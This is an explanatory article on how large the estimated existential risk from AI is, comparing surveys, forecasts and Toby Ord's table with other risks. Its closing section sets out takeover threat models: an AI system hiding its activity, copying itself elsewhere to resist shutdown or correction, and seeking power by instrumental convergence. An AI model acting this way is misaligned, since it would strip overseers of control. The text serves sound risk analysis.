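# How much of the estimated existential risk comes from AI, and why most of it is assigned to powerful future systems

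## What the estimates measure and which AI systems they concern

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Estimates by philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters range from practically zero to near certainty. Those who also estimate other dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts, often give AI the largest share of the total risk, and most of that share concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

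The idea reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The sentence gives no probability or date and does not describe the AI in question, though the Center specified "advanced, future AI systems" in the press release. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble said the statement was meant to open up discussion. The statement is good evidence that many prominent researchers take the danger seriously,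 but not of how large they think it is.

### Four outcomes

The forecasting studies cited here define a *global catastrophe* as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which today means over 800 million people. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people and then ended would qualify.

For *extinction*, the same pandemic would also have to reach people on remote islands and in isolated settlements, and something would have to stop the survivors from recovering. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated such risks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports that doubters argued that millions of people live remotely and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. The superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate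 short-range forecasts, gave a median of 2.13% for a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The AI experts gave 12% and 3%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that both groups expected humanity to survive most AI catastrophes.

*Disempowerment* is the permanent loss of human control over humanity's future, with or without extinction. Governments and companies might hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until they had no realistic way to take the decisions back. This could happen without anyone dying, so a forecast that counts only deaths would miss it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, require the loss of control to be permanent, so they do not count dependence on machines or a temporary surrender of control.

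*Existential catastrophe* is the umbrella term. It takes in extinction, disempowerment that permanently and drastically damages humanity's prospects, and a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. Sienicki and Sienicki split its probability into two branches, which in words come to:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(civilisation-scale catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given that catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

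Some invented numbers show why the last term matters. Suppose a civilisation-scale catastrophe has a 4% chance of happening, and one in ten such catastrophes would end in an existential outcome. Together these contribute 0.4% to the existential risk. If gradual disempowerment adds another 2%, the total is 2.4%, and most of it comes from futures without such a catastrophe.

It is debatable whether disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith treats the claim that the unintended and permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone would be one as a separate premise. He notes that a reader who expects AI systems acting on their own values to create a good future may think the loss much smaller. That reader could accept every forecast about what AI will do and still give a lower estimate of existential risk.

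The choice of outcome can more than double a figure even when one person supplies all the numbers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces the parts:

- 22% for a takeover by AI systems, with most people dying in half of that (11%)
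- 9% for the death of most people in other ways, such as a more destructive war
- 15% for other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia

Someone quoting Christiano could therefore accurately report 46% (irreversible damage), 22% (takeover) or 20% (most people die). None of the three is a probability of extinction. Christiano himself labels the same 9% "most humans die" and, a few lines later, "extinction". Scholars sometimes blur such terms on purpose. The review *Extinction of the human species*, for example, uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably.

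### A degree of belief

The probabilities in this field are degrees of belief. An insurer can count house fires and divide by the number of houses, but no one has watched a series of civilisations build advanced AI and recorded how many survived. Someone who gives 5% is about as confident of catastrophe as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty balls. The title of the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), describes the forecasts this way.

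Two well-informed people can therefore hold very different figures without either having miscounted. Karger and colleagues found that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. Events will not easily settle the disagreement either. A safe century would not refute someone who gave 5%, since that estimate allowed for one.

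Degrees of belief still have to obey the rules of probability, so readers can check whether a person's estimates are consistent. In consistent estimates, extinction by 2100 is no more likely than existential catastrophe by 2100, because existential catastrophe includes extinction. Similarly, an outcome is no more likely by 2050 than the same outcome is by 2100, because the later deadline includes the earlier period.

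People in the field often call their estimate their "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. The term began as a half-joking shorthand in online discussions and spread to newspapers in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines it as a subjective probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that there is no standard method for estimating it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes values ranging from effectively zero, for the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Part of this gap is real disagreement, but part may arise because people are answering different questions. Grey and Segerie observe that many experts give no time span, and that "doom" means extinction to some and disempowerment to others.

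### Period and condition

A risk that looks negligible over one year can be large over a lifetime. Let *r* be the risk in each year and *n* the number of years. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the risk over the whole period is what remains:

Risk over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

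With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90.5%, so the century risk is about 9.5%. Adding the annual risks gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts risk in years after a catastrophe has already happened. The error grows with the annual risk, and at 1% a year, adding gives 100% when the correct answer is about 63%.

The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous. That may be reasonable for asteroids, but hardly anyone believes it of AI. The superforecasters in the tournament put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. If they had spread the 0.38% evenly over the years, their 2030 figure would have been about 0.04%, some 400 times what they gave. They placed almost all of the risk decades ahead, and so presumably in systems unlike those of 2022. The philosopher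 Toby Ord's 10% estimate for AI runs to 2120 and covers every kind of existential catastrophe, so Hadshar cautions that his estimates and the tournament's are not directly comparable.

An estimate also depends on whether it assumes that some other event happens first. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, arrives this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Leaving other routes to catastrophe aside, the overall risk is half of 10%, or 5%. Both figures accurately describe the same belief, but the 10% is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened, and people often quote such figures without stating the condition.

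After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. These comparisons are rough because the follow-up question asked about "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause, and only 23 experts answered it.

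The estimates also depended on the wording of the condition. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. When they replaced AGI with "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous record, the experts' median for 2100 fell from 6% to 3%.

### Narrow, general and powerful systems

Older writing on AI divided systems into two kinds: "narrow" AI, such as a chess program, and "general" AI, which could work on any problem and which nobody had built. When authors said the danger lay with general AI, readers therefore understood that they meant future systems.

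That shorthand has stopped working. A single model in use in 2026 can translate a letter, write software, explain a legal clause and, when its users connect it to tools, carry out a long series of steps on its own. By the old test of breadth it is general. It is still not the kind of system that the large estimates are about. Three classes are needed:

- A *narrow system* does one kind of task, such as recognising faces or predicting the shapes of proteins.
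- *Today's general systems* are the general-purpose models and agents in use in 2026.
- A *powerful future system* outperforms humans at nearly all tasks that bring power, including strategy, research and persuasion. It may be one system or many copies working together.

Powerful future systems differ from today's models in how well they perform compared with people, and on which tasks. Several common terms, including AGI, mark points on that scale. The AI Impacts surveys of researchers use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Estimates that assume superintelligence therefore concern more capable systems than estimates that assume AGI.

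The classes do not separate safe systems from dangerous ones. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that serious control problems can arise well before AI surpasses people in every field, if institutions deploy a limited system widely enough or connect it to important decisions. A system with little autonomy can also help someone who wants to do harm.

Three further terms describe how the harm comes about. A *misaligned* system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Misuse* means that a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, for instance by asking for help with a biological weapon, even though the system may work as designed. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems, whether because a system resists them or because society depends on it too heavily. Some estimates cover only misaligned systems, while others also cover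 misuse.

### What a quoted figure must state

An estimate can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% band when the audience at a public event at Harvard was asked nearly the same question. That audience had chosen to attend, and its version of the question added a remark about "unimpeded" development, so the gap has several causes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the median answer of 241 language models to the survey's question. The models' answers varied far less than the human experts' did, but this agreement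 is only weak support for the 10% figure if the models learned their answers from much the same text.

A figure is usable when it comes with the outcome, the period, any condition, the kind of system, and the person or group whose judgement it is. Here are four of the figures above with those details.

| Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition | Kind of system | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
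| 0.38% | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive because of AI | By 2100 | None | Any AI | Median of 88 superforecasters, 2022 |
| 6% | Human extinction, cause not stated | By 2100 | AGI by 2070 | AI that can replace human labour, or equally transformative AI | Median of 23 experts in the tournament's follow-up |
| 46% | Irreversible damage to humanity's future | Within ten years of building powerful AI | Powerful AI is built (implied) | "Powerful AI" | Paul Christiano |
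| 5% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Not stated | None | "Future AI advances" | Median of 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 |

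## Estimating the risks that do not come from AI

Calling AI the largest source of existential risk requires estimates for the other sources. Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are the easiest to estimate, because humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are harder to estimate because their track record is very short, and published estimates for engineered pandemics differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

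### Natural hazards and the survival record

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to estimate the highest plausible risk of extinction from natural causes. This method accounts for hazards that nobody has discovered, which a sum of estimates for known hazards would leave out. Toby Ord sketched the argument in an interview published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of ending the species in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99<sup>2,000</sup>, or about two in a billion, so the true risk is almost certainly much lower than 1% per century.

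To get a firm upper limit, let *p* be the chance of natural extinction in any one year, and ask how large *p* would have to be for 200,000 years of survival to be a one-in-a-million piece of luck:

(1 − *p*)<sup>200,000</sup> = 0.000001

Taking the 200,000th root of both sides gives 1 − *p* ≈ 0.999931, so *p* is about 0.000069, or 1 in 14,000. A risk this high would make humanity's survival a million times less likely than a risk close to zero would. This does not mean there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the risk is higher.

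A limit of 1 in 14,000 a year comes to about 0.7% over a century, which is not negligible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also give lower limits, in which they have less confidence. If we exclude only the rates that would have given humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long, the limit falls to 1 in 87,000 a year, or roughly 0.1% a century. Applying the same test to the two million years of the genus *Homo* gives 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century. Ord's own estimate for all natural risk is also about 0.01% a century, which matches the lowest of these limits and is some 70 times lower than the highest.

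One objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can date its own fossils. If science takes 200,000 years to develop, every species that does this calculation will find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous its world has been.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues respond by treating the arrival of science as a chance event. Suppose that natural disasters typically ended a species like ours after 1,000 years, and that science typically took a million years to appear. Nearly all such species would die out before developing science. The few that developed it would do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, and would therefore have a short history. Humans have a long history, which is evidence against a high risk even after allowing for the bias. In the simplest version of the model, allowing for the bias raises the strict limit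 only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

This answer fails if science could not have come early. If it always took nearly 200,000 years to develop, the record would provide almost no evidence about the risk. The paper argues that so rigid a timetable is implausible, because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. That is evidence that the pace of cultural change varied, but it falls well short of showing that science could have arrived within 10,000 years. It is more reassuring that the limits fit data that the bias hardly affects. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years, and even the higher estimates for mammals are only about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years.

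There is also direct evidence for some hazards. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and *Extinction of the human species* puts the chance that one of that size hits the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Most such impacts would probably not kill everyone. Eruptions are harder to rule out. The Indonesian supervolcano Toba erupted 74,000 years ago, and estimates of how often eruptions on that scale occur range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million. But volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could end the species.

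The survival record only covers hazards that have stayed the same or declined. An asteroid that would once have flattened an empty forest could now be mistaken for a nuclear attack and provoke retaliation, and a disease that would once have died out in one valley can now spread by air travel. The same review cites the risk researcher Seth Baum, who objects that the calculation ignores how natural shocks interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. The objection is fair, but according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, anyone who thinks natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger at least 14-fold, or 870-fold under the most optimistic limit.

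### Disasters that would leave survivors

The same method barely constrains the risk from nuclear weapons. They have existed since 1945, and surviving 81 years with them only rules out an annual extinction risk above about 2.8%, the level at which humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long. Researchers therefore judge how likely a disaster is and how likely it would be to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, then multiply the two. The second probability is usually small, because a disaster has to reach everyone to cause extinction.

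The main way a nuclear war could kill billions of people is through a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail for years. *Extinction of the human species* cites modelling by Xia and colleagues in which a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and a milder outcome. Even the worse result leaves about 3 billion people alive. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said he had not put the risk higher partly because there is no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to extinction.

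During the Cuban Missile Crisis, John F. Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combine his lower figure with an assumption that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction. This gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for 1962 alone, over four times their strict limit for natural causes. But the result depends on the 0.1% figure, which is only an illustration.

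Aird's (2020) database of published estimates contains an example of this sensitivity. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global disaster, multiplied an annual probability of nuclear war by the damage that seven survey respondents, himself included, expected from one. He got a loss of 0.29% of humanity's future potential each year. Anders Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, adapted the same model and got 0.051%. If it held for a century, even Sandberg's figure would add up to about 5%, fifty times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. Expected loss of potential is not quite the same as the probability of a catastrophe, but that difference can hardly explain a gap this large.

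The existential risk from climate change depends on how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes, and how much damage the warming does. Nearly all the risk lies in the extremes of each. Ord reports good news on emissions and warming. Emissions are now heading for the lower half of the range that climate scientists once considered, well below the pathway behind many of the direst predictions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has also narrowed its likely range for how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. A reader of the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited* replied that the IPCC now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it used to, which could offset some of this good news.

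Severe warming could bring famine, displacement and war, but it would have to make almost the whole planet uninhabitable to kill everyone directly. *Extinction of the human species* reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider that risk very low. But Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have barely studied the worst cases. One model, for instance, predicts that some clouds would break up at very high carbon dioxide levels and add another 8°C of warming, though the researchers who built it stress that the result is uncertain.

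*Pandemics.* The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and epidemics carried by Europeans may have killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Neither came close to causing human extinction. To do that, a disease would have to kill or sterilise almost everyone. Natural selection does not favour such a virus, because killing the host often hinders the virus's spread.

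In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord rated engineered pandemics some 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, because someone may be trying to make an engineered virus as deadly as possible. He attributed little of this risk to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or lethal in order to study it, because the result is still close to the wild disease. He was more worried about military programmes, and about cults that want to kill everyone but have fewer resources. These are reasons to expect a higher risk, but they don't determine how much higher. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism at 0.00019% a year, according to Aird's database. Over a century that is about 0.02%, compared with Ord's estimate of 3%.

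### Ord's table

The estimates in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) are his personal judgements of the chance that each cause will bring about an existential catastrophe by 2120.

| Cause | Ord's odds | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
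| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |
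| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

Natural pandemics appear among the human-made risks because modern travel and medicine have changed them so much. The one in ten estimate for AI multiplies a one in two chance of building something more intelligent than humanity by a one in five chance of existential catastrophe if that happens.

Ord means the numbers to show the right order of magnitude, and warns readers not to treat them as objective or precise. He says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. He also assumes that humanity will make a serious effort to reduce the dangers. Without that effort, he thinks the total would be about twice as high.

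In the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird wrote that he knew of no other set of estimates nearly as comprehensive, but he doubted that anyone could get even the order of magnitude right for most of these risks. He was also unsure what Ord's 10% estimate for AI covers. Ord writes mostly about a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. If the 10% leaves out the last two, Ord's figure for AI as a whole would be higher.

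Aird was also surprised by the size of the two catch-all rows. "Other human-made risks" includes lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. This row and the one for unforeseen risks add up to more than five percentage points, over fifty times the figure for nuclear war. Nearly a third of Ord's total comes from dangers that are highly speculative or that nobody has thought of yet.

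The table assigns each catastrophe to its direct cause, which understates the importance of some events. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that war between great powers adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the century. That is over ten times the table's estimate for nuclear war, because a great-power war could also drive states to build other dangerous weapons or stop them from cooperating.

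Some critics think the largest figures are far too high. James Fodor, whose reply to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum is in the database that Aird compiled, gave 0.05% for unaligned AI and 0.0002% for extinction from an engineered pandemic. He reached the pandemic figure by multiplying five steps:

- a pathogen that could kill everyone is biologically possible (1%)
- it becomes feasible to make one within the century (10%)
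- someone makes and releases it (20%)
- public health measures fail in every major country (10%)
- medicine fails to produce a treatment or vaccine in time (10%)

Fodor said that nobody should take his numbers very seriously and that he gave them to show how far he disagreed. Other forum users disputed his inputs, including the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who offered much higher figures for AI. A chain like this can easily mislead, because a pathogen deadly enough to pass the first test would probably also be hard to contain and treat, so the last two steps should be likelier than they would be for an ordinary disease. Ord's 3% is not broken into steps, which makes it harder to say where it goes wrong. *Extinction of the human species* notes that the philosopher David Thorstad has also argued that Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and climate change are too high.

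In his 2024 talk, Ord gave no new numbers and said that none of the four risks he discussed had changed very much. He thought climate risk had gone down and nuclear risk had gone up, citing the war in Ukraine, a collapse in funding for arms-control work, and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which was due to expire in February 2026. For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes with no clear direction. Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions, for example, but scientists had produced vaccines within a year. On AI, he welcomed the new attention from governments but worried about the race between the largest technology companies. He was also somewhat reassured that language models are not inherently agents, though this is less reassuring now that companies routinely turn them into agents.

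### Two ways to work out AI's share

The simplest way to get the AI share from Ord's table is to divide his figure for AI by his total:

10% ÷ 16.7% = 60%

The alternative is to ask how much the total would fall if the risk from AI disappeared. This means removing the AI row and recombining the others. If the causes are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one. The terms below are for natural risks, natural pandemics, the three 1-in-1,000 risks, the two 1-in-30 risks and the other human-made risks:

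0.9999 × 0.9999 × 0.999<sup>3</sup> × 0.9667<sup>2</sup> × 0.98 ≈ 0.913

That leaves a risk of about 8.7% without AI. Including AI multiplies the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe by 0.9, to about 0.822, so the total risk is 17.8%. Removing AI therefore cuts the total by 9.1 percentage points, or 51%.

The 60% and 51% figures differ for two reasons. First, in some futures AI would cause a catastrophe but something else would have caused one anyway, so removing AI would not save them. On these numbers, such futures account for about 0.9 percentage points. Second, Ord's rows do not quite fit his total. Subtracting 10% from 16.7% leaves 6.7% for everything else, but the other rows combine to 8.7%. Rounding may explain the whole mismatch, since all the rows together give 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. The risks may also be correlated. If a badly governed world is vulnerable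 to AI, pandemics and war all at once, the catastrophes fall in the same futures more often, and the total is lower than independence implies.

The 51% is the better guide to how much it matters to reduce the risk from AI, because it leaves out the futures that would be lost anyway. But the choice of method matters much less than the uncertainty in the inputs. If the AI figure is a third as large, as Ord allows, and the other rows stay the same, the share drops from 51% to about 26%. If it is three times as large, the share rises to about 76%. With Fodor's figures for AI and engineered pandemics in place of Ord's, the share falls below 1%, and the two catch-all rows account for most of the remaining risk.

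### The 2008 conference survey

Ord's total is close to one from an informal survey that the Future of Humanity Institute circulated in July 2008 at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Participants gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported these medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The last column is the extinction figure divided by the figure for a billion deaths.

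| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
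| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Overall risk of extinction | – | – | 19% | – |

The last column is only a rough guide because it divides one median by another. The participants thought a natural pandemic and superintelligent AI equally likely to kill a billion people, but they thought AI a hundred times more likely to kill everyone. They seem to have expected a superintelligence that killed a billion people to kill everyone else too. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were asked about AI of any kind, expected humanity to survive most AI catastrophes.

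The 19% estimate only weakly supports Ord's one in six. It covers only extinction, so if anything it should be lower than Ord's figure. Aird warns that such estimates are unlikely to be independent, since many of the people who make them have read one another's work or talked at length. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating their results with caution. They excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they suspected that dividing the risk into a list of vivid possibilities had influenced the answers.

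The AI share is also much smaller in the survey. Dividing the 5% for AI by the overall 19% gives 26%, the same share as nanotechnology weapons, which Ord does not list separately. This calculation is less reliable than the same one on Ord's table, where one person supplied every number. The survey's categories overlap, since nuclear wars are also wars, and it had no row for climate change or asteroids. Even with a perfect list of causes, the median estimates for each cause would not necessarily add up to the median estimate for the total, because they can come from different people.

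Suppose three people each put the total risk at 10%, and the first blames only AI, the second only nanotechnology and the third only pandemics. The median for each cause is zero, so the medians add up to zero even though everyone expects a 10% risk. If each person instead splits the 10% equally between two causes, and each leaves out a different one, the median for each cause is 5% and the medians add up to 15%. Dividing the AI median by the median total gives an AI share of 0% in the first case and 50% in the second, although people assign AI one third of the risk on average in both. To avoid this, a survey has to work out each person's AI share before combining the answers. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers separately for each question, so readers cannot match up each person's answers to calculate these shares.

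## What an AI system would need in order to end or disempower humanity

Ord's figure for AI assumes that people build something more intelligent than humanity, and most other large estimates assume something similar, because no single ability would be enough to end or disempower humanity. An AI system would need a goal that conflicts with human survival or control, the ability to carry out long plans, means of acting in the world and the ability to resist correction. To cause extinction, it would probably also have to keep running without human maintenance. A system that lacked one of these could still cause a terrible disaster, but people would have a much better chance of recovering from it.

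Because all the conditions have to hold together, moderate increases in the chance of meeting each one can raise the risk a great deal. As an invented example, suppose a system has a 20% chance of having a dangerous goal and a 50% chance of meeting each of the other four conditions. If these chances are independent, the chance that it meets all five is 0.2 × 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 1.25%. If the 50% chances rise to 90%, the result is 13%, about ten times higher. However capable the system becomes, the result cannot exceed the 20% chance that it has a dangerous goal, which is why so much of the argument about AI risk concerns goals.

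### The five conditions

A conflicting goal need not involve a wish to harm people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs. A person or group, such as a cult, could also supply the goal. Without a conflicting goal, a system may cause accidents, but it has no reason to continue once its operators object. Some kinds of AI might never meet this condition. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause extinction. Most of the counterarguments they address involve some part of such a system taking over its behaviour.

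The ability to carry out long plans matters because taking control of a society would involve many steps, and some would fail. If a plan needs all 100 of its steps to work and each works 99% of the time, the whole plan works about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it works about 90% of the time. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes can succeed with lower reliability per step. A system that loses track of its plan after a few hours might break into a company's computers or shut down a power grid, but it could not follow up while people repaired the damage.

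An AI system could act through money, computer access, robots, official authority or people willing to follow its instructions. Without any of these, it can only give advice, which has no effect unless someone follows it. But it might not have to seize them. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* that people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war.

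People normally end a computer failure by switching off the machine, restoring a backup or changing the program. To withstand correction, an AI system would have to hide what it was doing, keep copies running elsewhere or make itself too useful to switch off. This ability is the main difference between a recoverable disaster and a permanent one. If an AI system killed a million people and its operators then stopped it, humanity would still control its future. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), today's systems would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown before they could cause humanity to lose control.

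Independence from human upkeep means that machines can run the power stations, repair the data centres and make replacement chips. Without it, a system that killed everyone would soon stop working, so a system with long-term goals would have a reason to keep people alive, at least for a while. It would not need to leave them in charge, because people could go on maintaining the machines under a government they no longer controlled. Dependence on human upkeep therefore protects against extinction much better than against disempowerment.

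### How an agent differs from an asteroid or a virus

A capable AI agent could read about a countermeasure, work out how it functions and choose another plan. An asteroid follows a predictable path whether or not anyone builds a shelter, and a virus can evolve around a vaccine only through random mutation and selection. An AI agent's ability to change plans gives less reason to expect that people in remote places would survive, because an agent whose goal required it could keep looking for a way to reach them.

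Software is also easy to copy. Training a skilled human takes decades, but once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as their computers allow, and an improvement to one can quickly spread to the rest. Switching off one copy achieves little if others keep running. The copies can work day and night, and they can read and write far faster than people. Speed helps less with physical processes, such as concrete setting or cells growing, which take a certain amount of time.

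Some of these differences make AI less dangerous. An AI system needs electricity, factories and spare parts, while a virus does not. Developers can also test an AI system, limit its access and change its training, though they may do this badly. People have no such control over how an asteroid or a supervolcano behaves.

### Why many goals could lead to seeking power

The most influential argument that capable AI systems would come into conflict with people assumes no particular final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates it with Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and so do money, information and computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore expects agents with very different final goals to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, an idea known as *instrumental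 convergence*.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith uses a version of this idea to connect ordinary misalignment with catastrophe. He argues that if a strategically aware system makes plans in pursuit of an objective its designers did not intend, we should by default expect it to seek power in some circumstances. He also notes that those circumstances may never occur. A system that would seize power only in a very strange situation is safe in practice if that situation never arises.

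Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of the argument in 2021. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and settle in any of nine other states. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the ten states is equally likely to be the one it values most, so there is a nine in ten chance that it does best by staying on. Their theorem covers a wide class of such problems. It applies when one choice keeps open at least as many options as another, meaning that relabelling the states would make the second set of options part of the first. If we reshuffle the agent's values among the states in every possible way, at least as many reshufflings favour the first choice as favour the second.

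Thorstad accepts that power is useful but thinks the argument needs much more than that. He distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. People also care about others, fairness and the law. Thorstad argues that to show AI systems would behave differently, one has to show that they would care so little about these things that they would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power.

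Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real systems from the theorem. In his modified version, the single shutdown state becomes a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. By the theorem's own reasoning, most reshufflings would now make the agent prefer counting sheep. Either designers therefore have an easy way to make agents safe, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. Training also does not pick values at random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and this is not a lucky accident, even though there are many other crimes he could commit against her.

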